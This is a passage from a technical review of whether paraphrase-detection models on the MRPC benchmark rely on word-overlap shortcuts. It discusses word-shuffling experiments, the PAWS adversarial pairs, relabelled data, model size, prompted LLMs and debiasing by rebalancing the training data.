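The researchers also swapped two random nouns in the first sentence of each pair, which leaves the grammar mostly intact. The models' answers stayed the same 96.5% of the time, so they labelled at least 93% of the altered paraphrases as paraphrases. This is the best evidence from altered MRPC pairs that models' answers depend little on who did what to whom. But some swaps leave the meaning much the same, and nobody relabelled the pairs, so these percentages are not error rates.

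One likely mechanism is a set of attention heads, components that determine how strongly each word's representation draws on the others. In RoBERTa, a few heads link matching words across the two sentences wherever they occur, and three of the 144 heads did 83% of this matching on MRPC. The researchers measured the effect of disabling such heads only on QNLI, a task about whether a passage answers a question. On examples the model had originally got right, accuracy fell from 100% to 75.5% when they disabled 15 word-matching heads, and to 97.0% when they disabled 15 random heads.

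*Out of Order* then tried to make RoBERTa more sensitive to word order by first training it to detect sentences in which two words had been swapped. After further training on MRPC, its accuracy on shuffled pairs fell from 83.9% to 72.9%, as intended. But its average accuracy on normal pairs rose only from 87.25% to 87.31%, much less than the change from classifying one more validation pair correctly. The paper presents this as an improvement, but on MRPC it mainly suggests that attending to word order does little to help predict the labels.

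Shuffling the words in one sentence does not make the models reject most paraphrase pairs, although it should if they relied mainly on similar structure. The results fit the bag-of-words shortcut better, but the models are not pure bag-of-words systems, because between 10% and 22% of their answers change when only the word order does. They could also use structure as a weaker cue, which researchers could test with pairs that have the same structure but different words.

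### Learning from shuffled text

A model could also learn about word order before it sees MRPC, during pretraining on large amounts of ordinary text. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained RoBERTa models on text with the words shuffled within each sentence, then trained them on normal MRPC pairs. They also pretrained a version without position information on ordinary text, so it could not detect word order at any stage.

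| Pretraining | MRPC validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 89.1 |
| Shuffled, with some four-word runs kept together | 86.9 |
| Fully shuffled | 86.1 |
| Ordinary text, no position information | 72.8 |
| None | 70.3 |

A baseline that always gives the same answer scores 68.4% on this validation set, so pretraining on fully shuffled text preserved about 85% of the usual improvement over it. RoBERTa seems to get most of what it needs for MRPC from learning which words occur together.

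The model without position information is the only true bag-of-words model in the table, and it did much worse, scoring 72.8%. This probably reflects its training more than a need for word order in MRPC, because Finch and colleagues' much simpler classifier reached 73.2% on the test set with a single measure of word overlap. On most of the other tasks, the model also did little better than one with no pretraining, so it may have learned poor representations of words.

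The models pretrained on shuffled text could still learn about word order from MRPC itself. To check this, Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the words in the MRPC training pairs, then tested the models on normal sentences. Accuracy fell noticeably but could exceed 80%. Word order helps, but a model can learn most of the task without it.

In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on shuffled text retained information about the original order, so shuffling does not remove all of it. They also found that many language tasks outside GLUE require word order, often to an extent that models cannot learn from the task's own training data. The weak effect of word order on MRPC therefore does not generalize to language understanding as a whole.

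### "Paraphrases" with almost no words in common

Overlap was not the only cue used by an ALBERT model that was right on 89.9% of MRPC pairs, since the model also accepted a pair with hardly any shared words. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, constructed strings of words to make the model as confident as possible in each label. In one pair that it classified as a paraphrase, the first string begins "mon submitted icus submit arboretum" and the second begins "lection rahul organizers postgraduate".

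The two strings in this pair share only one word in ten, "them", though Singla and colleagues say the pair has no vocabulary in common. The synthetic pairs that the model classified as non-paraphrases also share about one word, so overlap cannot explain why the model labelled this pair differently.

They suggest that ALBERT matches the two strings by similarity in its internal representations, which need not correspond to shared words. Alternatively, it may have learned which individual words go with each label. Singla and colleagues measured this association in MRPC and found that "experts" and "said" are strongly linked to paraphrases, while "drug" and "biological" are linked to non-paraphrases. The words in the synthetic pairs tended to have above-average associations with the label the model chose. Ji and Eisenstein's classifier could have learned a similar shortcut, based on the subjects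 of news stories.

The paper prints only two synthetic pairs for each label, all built specifically to produce these answers. They show that ALBERT can label a pair "paraphrase" without much word overlap, but not that it often does so on real news sentences, where overlap could still be its main cue.

### Unfamiliar text as an explanation

The main objection to all these tests is that the altered inputs are unnatural. A model trained on edited news might give strange answers to scrambled sentences because it has never seen any, and those answers would be weak evidence of how it handles normal ones. People can often work out what a scrambled sentence was meant to say, so a model that gives the same answer after scrambling is not clearly wrong.

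Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, separated the effect of unnatural text from the effect of losing word-order information. They shuffled the words in both sentences, then had a program guess a natural order for each sentence separately, using only its words. The program repeatedly cuts a sentence into pieces and rearranges them, keeping a new order if the language model GPT-2 rates it as more likely. The scores below are averages over 32 BERT models trained on normal MRPC pairs.

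| Word order in the validation pairs | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.6 | 88.0 |
| Guessed from the words | 81.0 | 86.1 |
| Random | 73.1 | 81.8 |
| Constant baseline | 68.4 | 81.2 |

Shuffling the words at random lowered BERT's accuracy by 10.5 points, and putting them into a guessed order recovered 7.9 of those points. About three-quarters of the drop therefore occurred because the shuffled text was unnatural, or because it lost order information that can easily be guessed from the words. This supports the objection that a fall in accuracy on shuffled text greatly overstates how much MRPC depends on the original word order.

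The result also supports the view that MRPC rarely tests word order. The guessed orders were often wrong. For instance, in a Wikipedia sentence, the program turned an essay by Mao that furthered Marx and Lenin's thesis into one by Marx and Lenin that furthered Mao's. If MRPC's labels often depended on such differences, these mistakes should have lowered BERT's score by more than 2.6 points.

Whitammer and colleagues say that bags of words explain at least 97% of the accuracy on MRPC, which is 81.0 divided by 83.6. This calculation credits the words with the 68.4% accuracy that a model can get by giving the same answer for every pair. The guessed order preserves 83% of BERT's improvement over that baseline. BERT also isn't working from a bag of words in this experiment, because GPT-2 has used what it learned about grammar to put the words back into sentences.

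Sinha and colleagues trained two models on shuffled MRPC pairs and tested them on normal sentences. The model pretrained on shuffled text did better than the one pretrained on ordinary text, another sign that unfamiliar text affects performance. The researchers suggest that the model pretrained on ordinary text represents shuffled and normal sentences very differently, so what it learns from one carries over poorly to the other.

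Models can also learn to recognise nonsense if their training includes it. Gupta and colleagues added a third label, "invalid", and trained RoBERTa on both normal and altered sentences. It then identified 99.8% of the altered MRPC inputs, while its accuracy on normal pairs fell only from 89.5% to 88.7%. MRPC has two labels and contains no nonsense, so training on it does not teach a model to recognise nonsense. Confident answers to scrambled sentences are therefore weak evidence that the model cannot detect word order.

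The objection is much weaker when the sentences remain readable. Swapping the order of the two sentences leaves their wording unchanged, so unfamiliar wording cannot explain why BERT changes 8.46% of its answers. Shi and Huang's replacements are an intermediate case, since crowdworkers rated the grammar of the modified MRPC sentences at 2.19 out of 3, compared with 2.40 for the originals. Sentences with swapped nouns are usually grammatical, and the models fail on them by keeping their answers when the meaning changes, as we would expect if they relied on shared words.

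## Tests on pairs built to defeat word overlap

A model that relies on word overlap should fail on sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning, like "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", and on pairs that mean the same thing but share few words. MRPC has few extreme examples of either kind, because its filters removed near-copies and required at least three shared words.

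An overlap rule wrongly accepts non-paraphrases that share many words and wrongly rejects paraphrases that share few. A model that defaults to "paraphrase" in uncertain cases also fails on the non-paraphrases but does well on the paraphrases. Training on MRPC, where two-thirds of the pairs are paraphrases, could produce either behavior, so telling them apart requires results on both kinds of pair.

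### How PAWS makes its pairs

The best-known collection of high-overlap pairs is PAWS, short for Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, made 108,463 pairs from Quora questions and Wikipedia sentences. Most of the non-paraphrases come from word swapping:

1. A program labels each word with its part of speech and marks the names of people, places and organisations. The labels form a template, in which New York and Florida fill two slots for places.
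2. The program refills the template with the sentence's own words, using each word once and only in a slot with the right label.
3. A language model scores the results. The program keeps the best new sentence unless it is much less likely than the original.

Only about 3% of the source sentences gave a usable swap. Annotators then corrected or rejected clumsy sentences, and five raters judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. The raters judged that 88% of the swapped pairs from Wikipedia and 67% of those from Quora were not paraphrases.

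A test set also needs paraphrases with high overlap, or a model could pass by rejecting everything. To get them, Zhang and colleagues translated Wikipedia sentences into German and then back into English, a method called back-translation. They kept results that had nearly the same words as the original and favoured those with a different word order. For example, "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" became "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia". Raters accepted 94.9% of these pairs.

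The final dataset contains only pairs on which at least four of the five raters agreed. *Towards Structure-aware Paraphrase Identification with Phrase Alignment Using Sentence Encoders* reports the average Jaccard similarity of each class:

| | Paraphrase pairs | Non-paraphrase pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 56.0% | 42.6% |
| PAWS, Wikipedia part | 84.5% | 85.0% |
| PAWS, Quora part | 95.2% | 96.8% |

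Word overlap does not distinguish paraphrases from non-paraphrases in PAWS. An overlap threshold learned from MRPC would label nearly every PAWS pair a paraphrase, because even the non-paraphrases share far more words than typical MRPC paraphrases do.

Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on Quora's question pairs, where it reached 90.5% accuracy. On the 677 test pairs in the Quora part of PAWS, its accuracy was 33.5%. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports a similar fall, from about 91.3% to 32.2%. *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (2022) points out that a model relying heavily on overlap would always answer "paraphrase" on these pairs. Only 191 of the 677 are paraphrases, so such a model would score 28.2%, only slightly below BERT.

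When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy on PAWS rose to 85.0% and its accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs stayed at 90.5%. A bag-of-words model given the same data improved only from 29.0% to 30.0% on PAWS. BERT could evidently use word order, but the Quora data had done little to teach it to, because about 80% of the Quora pairs with identical words are paraphrases. None of these models was trained on MRPC, so the result is only indirect evidence about it.

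### From MRPC to PAWS

Liu and Soh directly tested how well models trained on MRPC perform on PAWS. They used two sizes of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, with 140 million and 400 million parameters. They trained each size on MRPC, on MRPC-R1 (their relabelled version of MRPC) and on PAWS, then tested the trained models on the 8,000 Wikipedia test pairs in PAWS. The scores are medians of five runs.

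| Training data | F1 on PAWS, DeBERTa-base | F1 on PAWS, DeBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 35.07 | 30.80 |
| MRPC-R1 | 50.83 | 55.22 |
| PAWS | 91.98 | 94.32 |

The MRPC-trained models clearly do badly, but Liu and Soh do not state which F1 they used, and the choice changes what the models were doing wrong. The test set has 3,536 paraphrase pairs, or 44.2%. A rule that accepts every pair has an F1 on paraphrases of 2 × 3,536 / (3,536 + 8,000), or 61.3. Its F1 on non-paraphrases is 0, so its macro F1 is 30.7. Other simple rules give different scores:

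| Rule | Macro F1 | F1 on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Always "paraphrase" | 30.7 | 61.3 |
| Always "non-paraphrase" | 35.8 | 0 |
| Accept half the pairs at random | 49.8 | 46.9 |

If the published scores are macro F1, DeBERTa-large accepted almost every pair after training on MRPC, as an overlap rule would. DeBERTa-base probably accepted about 95% of them. (Its score is also close to that of a model that rejects everything, but it would be odd for the two sizes to fail in opposite ways.)

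If the scores are F1 on paraphrases, the models did nearly the reverse of what an overlap rule would do. A score of 30.80 would mean that DeBERTa-large accepted no more than about a quarter of the pairs, unless its choices were worse than chance. It would have rejected most of the paraphrases even though the two sentences in each share nearly all their words, which would be strong evidence against an overlap rule.

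The reported scores are more likely to be macro F1 than F1 on paraphrases. Liu and Soh scored each model on PAWS's development pairs after every 50 training steps and kept the version with the best F1. Models trained on MRPC often start by labeling nearly every pair a paraphrase, because most of the training pairs are paraphrases. Under F1 on paraphrases, such an early version would have scored about 61, and they would have kept it. DeBERTa-large also scored exactly 30.80 on both the development and test pairs, which is easier to explain if it gave nearly every pair the same label.

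A model that labels PAWS pairs as paraphrases may not be relying on word overlap. Every PAWS pair has high overlap, so a model that accepts pairs because their words match gives the same answers as one that accepts any unfamiliar pair. Liu and Soh did not test their models on paraphrases with low overlap, which could have distinguished these explanations.

An experiment without retraining shows more clearly how differently the two datasets depend on sentence structure. *Towards Structure-aware Paraphrase Identification with Phrase Alignment Using Sentence Encoders* first compared BERT's representations of whole sentences, labelling a pair a paraphrase if their similarity passed a threshold. It then split each sentence into verbs with their subjects, objects and other attached phrases, and compared the matching pieces. This raised accuracy from 56.75% to 62.58% on the Wikipedia part of PAWS,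 but only from 70.38% to 70.61% on MRPC, a gain of four test pairs.

### Why the relabelled corpus does better

Liu and Soh credit the improvement with MRPC-R1 to more consistent labels. But relabelling also reduced the share of paraphrases from two-thirds to a third or less, and a model trained on mostly non-paraphrases will reject more pairs. This tendency alone can raise macro F1 substantially on PAWS, where more than half the pairs are non-paraphrases.

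A model that rejected half the PAWS pairs at random would have a macro F1 of 49.8. DeBERTa-base scored 50.83 after training on MRPC-R1, so it may have learned almost nothing about which pairs to reject. DeBERTa-large scored 55.22, an improvement of 24 points, but about 19 of those points could have come from rejecting more pairs at random.

The new labels are also unlikely to help with word order. Liu and Soh relabelled pairs because their names or quantities did not match, but a swapped PAWS sentence contains the same names and quantities as the original. A model that had perfectly learned the MRPC-R1 standard and nothing else would accept nearly all the swapped pairs as paraphrases.

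Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GAPX*, give a more general reason to doubt that the extra non-paraphrases taught the models much. They argue that models fail on new datasets mainly because of non-paraphrases, which are collected differently for each dataset. Quora's come from questions on similar topics, for example, and those in PAWS come mainly from swapped words. Zhou and colleagues trained one model on paraphrases and another on non-paraphrases, then gave the second less weight on unfamiliar pairs. Across seven tests on new datasets, their method improved macro F1 by an average of 11.5% over standard models. The tests did not include MRPC, but its non-paraphrases also came from an unusual source, the mistakes of a classifier.

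The explanation would be different if the scores were F1 on paraphrases. Both MRPC-R1 scores would still be below 61.3, the score for calling every pair a paraphrase, and the models could have improved just by calling more pairs paraphrases. Matching names and quantities might well have led them to do so. Under either reading, most of the gain can be explained without better labels. A useful control would keep MRPC's original labels but match the class balance of MRPC-R1.

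### Paraphrases with different wording

The second kind of challenge pair is harder to make automatically, because a program that changes most of the words usually changes the meaning too. Nighojkar and Licato (2021) paid people to write such pairs for *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*. They showed each participant a sentence and asked for another with the same meaning but as different a structure as possible. About half of the starting sentences came from MRPC and the rest from a collection of machine translations from Czech.

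A participant could check the reward for a sentence before submitting it. The formula, in dollars, was:

reward = mi / (1 + e^(5 × BLEURT))²

Here mi is 1 if each sentence implies the other and 0 if not, so a change of meaning earned nothing. BLEURT is a similarity score from a model trained on human ratings, and usually falls between −2.2 and 1.1. The lower it is, the higher the reward:

| BLEURT score | Reward if the meaning is the same |
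|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.01 |
| 0 | $0.25 |
| −0.5 | $0.85 |
| −1 | $0.99 |

A low BLEURT score does not guarantee low word overlap. Rewriting "Treatment successful" as "The treatment was succesful" (with the misspelling) hardly changes the wording, but it scored −0.871 and was worth about 97 cents. Another rewrite, in which a participant turned the MRPC sentence "Two years later, the insurance coverage would begin" into "The insurance will start in two years", scored 0.281 and was worth about 4 cents.

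The human-written set has 5,007 pairs, including failed attempts, and Nighojkar and Licato treat 65% of them as paraphrases. A RoBERTa model that they trained on pairs of tweets had an MCC of 0.358 on the MRPC test set and 0.222 on the human-written set. They describe the second result as barely better than random, although random guessing would give an MCC of 0.

They then retrained RoBERTa on some of the human-written pairs and many more that a text-generating model had produced in the same task. The table shows RoBERTa's MCC on 1,261 held-out human-written pairs.

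| Training data | MCC on held-back pairs |
|---|---|
| Tweets only | 0.218 |
| Tweets and machine-written pairs | 0.437 |
| Tweets and human-written pairs | 0.440 |
| Tweets and both kinds | 0.525 |

Some of the machine-written pairs and many of the held-back pairs started from MRPC sentences, so the same starting sentence could appear in both training and testing. This probably matters little, because RoBERTa still scored 0.488 when the machine-written pairs came only from tweets and the human-written pairs were added.

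These results are often relevant to paraphrase datasets in general, but they are weak evidence about MRPC because RoBERTa was never trained on it. MRPC supplied starting sentences for the adversarial pairs and an ordinary test. RoBERTa did poorly on this unfamiliar dataset even without adversarial pairs. Its MCC on the ordinary test was 0.358, lower than the 0.41 of Wan and colleagues' overlap classifier, which was trained on MRPC's labels.

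The labels are also a problem because they came from another RoBERTa model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. That model labeled "Fracture a leg!" as equivalent to "Break a leg!", but labeled a pair as not equivalent when the only notable change was from "Fort Lauderdale" to "Fort Lauderdale, Florida". Some of the improvement after retraining may therefore come from learning this model's labeling patterns. The model also counts sentences as equivalent only if each implies the other, which is a stricter standard than MRPC's raters used.

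The human-written set does not fully reverse the overlap shortcut either, since Nighojkar and Licato found that pairs with higher BLEURT scores were still more likely to count as paraphrases. A test for an overlap rule would ideally train a model on MRPC and measure its recall on the paraphrases with the fewest shared words.

### Pairs that are partly equivalent

Both kinds of challenge pair require a yes-or-no answer. Peng, Weir and Weeds (2023), in *Testing Paraphrase Models on Recognising Sentence Pairs*, examined whether models detect how much two sentences differ. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on Quora and PAWS together, so the training data already included many pairs with swapped words.

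In their first test, Peng and colleagues took paraphrase pairs from PAWS and had the language model GPT-2 add text to one sentence. BERT and RoBERTa recognised the original pairs almost perfectly. After five extra words, they still classified many of the pairs as paraphrases, which the researchers counted as errors because the sentences no longer had exactly the same meaning. Accuracy recovered substantially only after about 20 extra words.

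MRPC's raters might have agreed with the models. They accepted the pair about a 15 percent fall in revenue even though one sentence had seven extra words. Peng and colleagues note that many MRPC paraphrases overlap only partly in meaning. Long additions also lower word overlap, so a model could start rejecting these pairs without understanding the added text.

Their second test kept the words fixed. They swapped two words or phrases in one sentence, then made a second and a third swap, creating three progressively worse matches for the other sentence. A model had to rank the true paraphrase above all three. Each swapped version contained exactly the same words as the sentence it was compared with, while the true paraphrase often used slightly different words.

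Peng and colleagues then used back-translation to reduce the true paraphrase's word overlap, lowering its average Jaccard similarity from 95% to 60% in the Quora part. The table shows how often each system ranked the true paraphrase first among the four candidates, which guessing would do 25% of the time. SimCSE and Sentence-BERT turn each sentence into a separate list of numbers and compare the lists, whereas the trained classifiers read both sentences together.

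| | Original paraphrase | Paraphrase with less overlap |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier | 76.2% | 73.0% |
| BERT classifier | 69.8% | 65.1% |
| SimCSE (based on BERT) | 71.4% | 31.8% |
| Sentence-BERT (second version) | 66.7% | 4.8% |

The test used only 63 groups of sentences, but the models differed greatly. SimCSE and Sentence-BERT depended heavily on shared words, even though Sentence-BERT had been trained on paraphrase data. The two classifiers depended on shared words much less, probably in part because their training included PAWS. Peng and colleagues did not test a model trained only on MRPC, and such a model could behave quite differently.

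### A new dataset can cause failure without any tricks

Models often do badly when they move between paraphrase datasets, even if nobody designed the new pairs to mislead them. In *Towards Domain-Generalizable Paraphrase Identification by Avoiding the Shortcut Learning*, Shen and Lam (2021) trained two older neural networks on tweets, Quora questions and computer science definitions, then tested them on 600 MRPC pairs, half of them paraphrases. Both networks had an accuracy of 52.9%, barely better than guessing.

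Their F1 scores imply that they classified about 65% of the paraphrases and 59% of the non-paraphrases as paraphrases. Finch and colleagues' word-overlap classifier did much better on balanced parts of MRPC, with an accuracy of at least 68.5%. Information about the typical overlap in MRPC's paraphrases was evidently more useful than training on 15,000 pairs from elsewhere.

Shen and Lam suspect that the networks relied on cue words specific to each training set. When they replaced the final layer with one that has to match all the words in the two sentences, accuracy on MRPC rose to 57.1% for one network and 64.5% for the other. This suggests that the original networks were missing useful information, but Shen and Lam did not test whether word overlap was the shortcut.

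Training on PAWS does not prepare a model for MRPC either. In *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) combined MRPC with nine other test sets and used them to test XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, after training it on PAWS. The model mislabelled 33.4% of MRPC pairs, about the same error rate as always answering "paraphrase". It also accepted as paraphrases 46.6% of pairs from another dataset that people had rated no more than moderately similar. The model had learned to handle PAWS's swapped sentences but not to reject more ordinary differences in meaning.

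Models trained on either dataset do poorly on the other, so poor results on PAWS are weaker evidence of a special reliance on overlap. If a model trained on word-order differences does no better on MRPC than one that always gives the same answer, the datasets must differ in other important ways.

### How much the definition of paraphrase matters

One such difference is how strictly each dataset defines a paraphrase. Michail and colleagues showed its effect by changing only the question they asked Llama 3, a general language model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the share of pairs the model mislabelled. For the last row, they also gave it four labelled examples from PAWS.

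| What they asked about the two sentences | Errors on English PAWS | Errors on MRPC |
|---|---|---|
| Are they paraphrases? | 34.8% | 23.6% |
| Are they semantically equivalent? | 33.6% | 45.9% |
| Do they express the same content? | 29.7% | 37.5% |
| Do they express the same content? (with examples) | 28.0% | 46.7% |

Every question that reduced errors on PAWS increased them on MRPC, by as much as 23 points. Llama 3's language ability was the same each time, so the difference must come from the standard it used for "paraphrase". A low score on one dataset can therefore mean that a model is using the other dataset's standard. But changing the question reduced errors on PAWS by less than 7 points, so the standard explains only a small part of Llama 3's difficulty there.

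MRPC's labelling could also have taught models to accept certain swaps. In one PAWS non-paraphrase pair, the first sentence says that the "Taunton Castle" was in Rio de Janeiro on August 1 and in Penang on October 31, and the second swaps the dates. If MRPC's generic tags had hidden both dates, the sentences would have seemed to agree, and the raters would probably have called them paraphrases.

Most swaps produce pairs that differ in meaning under any reasonable definition of paraphrase, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" MRPC's raters tolerated missing details, but nothing in their instructions suggests that they should ignore who did what.

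The results after retraining are also evidence against a basic conflict between the datasets' definitions of paraphrase. BERT learned PAWS without losing accuracy on Quora. The same happened in Russian with news headlines, which are closer to MRPC's text. In *RuPAWS*, Martynov, Krotova and colleagues (2022) translated 8,814 PAWS pairs into Russian and had native speakers relabel them. They tested RuBERT, a Russian version of BERT, trained on headline pairs from the ParaPhraser dataset.

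| RuBERT's training data | Accuracy on headlines | Accuracy on RuPAWS |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 85.0% | 39.1% |
| Headlines and RuPAWS | 84.6% | 79.0% |

RuBERT at first scored 39.1% accuracy and an F1 of 56.2 on RuPAWS, exactly what it would have scored by accepting every pair, since about 39% of the pairs are paraphrases. (The paper also counts 741 paraphrases among 1,673 test pairs, or 44%, but that count does not fit its scores.) Only 6% of the non-paraphrase headline pairs had an n-gram overlap above 0.5, compared with 47% of the non-paraphrases in RuPAWS, so RuBERT had seen few similar-looking pairs that it needed to reject.

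After training on both datasets, RuBERT could apply both labeling standards and lost almost no performance on headlines. Its first failure therefore came more from gaps in the training data than from incompatible labels. The two sentences in an MRPC non-paraphrase look more alike than those in a ParaPhraser non-paraphrase, which should make the problem less severe, but MRPC's filters left out the same kind of swapped pair.

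### Separating overlap from a change of subject

PAWS also differs from MRPC in subject and style, since its sentences come from Wikipedia and Quora. BERT trained on Quora questions failed on Quora questions with swapped words, so a model can fail without a change of subject. Liu and Soh's experiment has no such comparison within one source for MRPC, because it changes the source of the sentences, the standard for a paraphrase and the amount of overlap all at once.

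The noun swaps in *Out of Order* come closest to filling this gap. They used MRPC's own news sentences, so unfamiliar topics cannot explain why the models rarely changed their answers. A better challenge set would include both swapped and heavily reworded versions of MRPC sentences, with new labels from raters who follow MRPC's original instructions.

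## Larger models and training data rebalanced against overlap

Most of the models that failed on high-overlap pairs had at most a few hundred million parameters and were trained on data in which shared words predicted the label. Either their size or their training data could explain the failures. A larger model might learn exceptions to an overlap rule that a smaller one misses, while relying on the rule would not improve a model's accuracy on training data without the correlation. Researchers have tested both explanations, but mostly with models trained on Quora's question pairs instead of MRPC.

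### Model size and length of training

In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) trained two sizes each of RoBERTa and ELECTRA, another relative of BERT, on Quora pairs and tested them on the Quora part of PAWS. They measured reliance on overlap as recall on paraphrases minus recall on non-paraphrases. They did not use MRPC. The scores below are medians of six runs.

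| | Accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs | Recall on PAWS paraphrases | Recall on PAWS non-paraphrases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One pass through the training data** | | | | |
| RoBERTa-base | 89.4 | 93.7 | 9.3 | 84.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 95.0 | 19.0 | 76.0 |
| ELECTRA-base | 90.0 | 89.3 | 17.5 | 71.8 |
| ELECTRA-large | 90.8 | 98.4 | 23.9 | 74.5 |
| **Six passes** | | | | |
| RoBERTa-base | 91.6 | 90.1 | 21.9 | 68.2 |
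| RoBERTa-large | 91.9 | 94.8 | 23.9 | 70.9 |
| ELECTRA-base | 91.8 | 89.5 | 35.1 | 54.4 |
| ELECTRA-large | 92.5 | 93.7 | 42.0 | 51.7 |

Bandel and colleagues conclude that larger models do consistently better. By their own measure, the gap between the two recalls, this is true in only two of the four comparisons, since the gap is wider for the larger ELECTRA after one training pass and for the larger RoBERTa after six. But the gap is a flawed measure, because a model that guessed at random would score a perfect 0. The average of the two recalls is more informative. It rises with model size in all four comparisons, by 3 to 8 points, and with longer training for every model.

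Larger models and longer training help but don't solve the problem. Even the best model, ELECTRA-large, labels 58% of the non-paraphrases as paraphrases. Its overall accuracy is 56.6%, lower than the 71.8% it would get by rejecting every pair. The same approach worked much better in natural language inference, where RoBERTa-large reached a median accuracy of 96% on a comparable high-overlap test.

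Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from rare examples, including the few that contradict the overlap rule. As evidence, they compared the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, before any training on these tasks. The large version of BERT had 15% lower perplexity than the base version on improbable sentences, but only 4% lower on probable ones. For RoBERTa, the differences were 33% and 8%.

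If this explanation is right, the benefit may be smaller for a model trained on MRPC. The most useful exceptions are non-paraphrases with nearly identical words, and MRPC's filters removed most of those. MRPC is also about a hundred times smaller than Quora's training set, so six passes through Quora cover as many examples as nearly 600 passes through MRPC. Liu and Soh compared two sizes of DeBERTa after training on MRPC, and the larger one scored slightly lower on PAWS.

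### Large language models on MRPC

*GLUE* scores for fine-tuned models give little evidence that size alone helps on MRPC. *Q3R* (2025) reports an F1 of 80.7 for Llama 3.2-3B after 100 passes through the training data, and 81.9 with a new training method. The constant baseline scores 79.9 on the test set and 81.2 on the validation set. Chen and colleagues' BERT, with roughly a thirtieth of the parameters, reached 88.0. The Llama result probably reflects a poor training setup more than a limit of the model, since it was a side experiment in a paper on another topic.

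Models prompted without training on MRPC are more interesting because they have not learned the corpus's correlations from thousands of labelled pairs. In an early test, *Can ChatGPT Understand Too?* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT whether the sentences in each pair had "the same semantics". ChatGPT accepted 88% of the paraphrases but rejected only 44% of the non-paraphrases, whereas a fine-tuned BERT rejected 92%. The sample had just 25 pairs of each kind, so the 44% has a standard error of about 10 points.

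Zhong and colleagues show two of the pairs that ChatGPT mistakenly called equivalent. In each pair, both sentences report a rise or a fall but give different values. The researchers attribute the non-paraphrase label to this difference. That may be wrong if the values were sums of money, because MRPC's raters could not see the amounts. Asking ChatGPT to reason step by step, with one worked example, raised its accuracy from 66% to 82%.

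*The Order Effect* (Guan, Roosta et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on all 1,725 test pairs. It reports precision, recall and F1 without saying which class the scores describe, but the scores for GPT-4o mini with two labelled examples in the prompt have four decimal places, which is enough to work it out. The recall of 0.5751 matches 992 correct answers out of all 1,725 pairs, while no whole number of correct answers out of the 1,147 paraphrases gives that figure. The recall is therefore almost certainly an average over both classes, weighted by their size, which is the same as accuracy. The published precision of 0.7485 fits the same weighting if GPT-4o mini labelled 462 paraphrases and 530 non-paraphrases correctly.

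| | Recall on paraphrases | Recall on non-paraphrases | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap only (Finch and colleagues) | 92 | 37 | 64 |
| ChatGPT, January 2023 (Zhong and colleagues) | 88 | 44 | 66 |
| GPT-4o mini (Guan and colleagues) | 40 | 92 | 66 |
| Fine-tuned BERT (Chen and colleagues) | 90 | 71 | 80 |

GPT-4o mini rejects most of MRPC's paraphrases, whereas the overlap classifiers lean toward accepting pairs. The sentences in those paraphrases usually share many words, so a simple preference for high overlap cannot explain its errors. It probably applies a stricter standard than the raters did and counts extra information as a difference in meaning. Llama 3 likewise made far more errors on MRPC when Michail and colleagues asked it about semantic equivalence.

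By the same weighting, GPT-4o classified 71% of the pairs correctly when given no examples and 77% when given two. Its scores, which have only two decimal places, could come from either a strict model or a very lenient one. Swapping the two sentences in each pair lowered its accuracy without examples to 69%, an effect that word overlap cannot cause.

All of these models are much weaker than the best ones available at the end of 2026, so their accuracy is a poor guide to what current models can do. A stronger model would still have the problem of standards, because a one- or two-sentence prompt cannot convey how much extra information MRPC's raters tolerated.

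### Could the models have seen the answers?

MRPC's test labels have been public for years, and Guan and colleagues took theirs from a copy that anyone can download. Language models are trained on large collections of web text, which could easily include such a copy. Michail and colleagues raise this concern about benchmarks in general, and they built most of their own test sets from data made for other tasks, partly to reduce this risk.

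The prompted results show little sign that the models recalled the labels. GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 57.5%, nine points below the constant baseline's, and a model that recalled and used the labels would do far better. Llama 3's answers also changed a great deal with the wording of the question. The pairs may still have been in the training data, because a model can be trained on a text without being able to reproduce it on request.

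Leakage would be a more serious concern if a model scored very highly without any training on MRPC. Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers matched the labels on only 80.8% of pairs, so a prompted model that reached 90% would have to have learned the raters' conventions somewhere, and the test labels would be an obvious possible source. High scores would be easier to interpret on newly collected pairs labelled under the same instructions.

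### Removing overlap from the training data

Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, rewrote training examples to try to stop models from learning the overlap shortcut. Their training data covered several tasks and included 10,000 Quora pairs, half of them paraphrases. An automatic method for finding misleading features identified three in the paraphrase data: lexical overlap, syntactic similarity and keyword similarity.

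The aim is for such a feature to have an information gain of zero, meaning that knowing it does not reduce uncertainty about the label. If Y is the label and B is the feature, this requires

P(Y|B) = P(Y)

for every value of B. In words, paraphrases must be equally common at every level of overlap. Sun and colleagues also want the labels to be balanced overall, so each level must contain the same number of paraphrases and non-paraphrases. They divided overlap into three levels, below 0.4, from 0.4 to 0.6, and above 0.6.

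An invented set of 1,000 pairs shows how this works.

| Word overlap | Paraphrases before | Non-paraphrases before | Paraphrases after | Non-paraphrases after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 250 | 175 | 175 |
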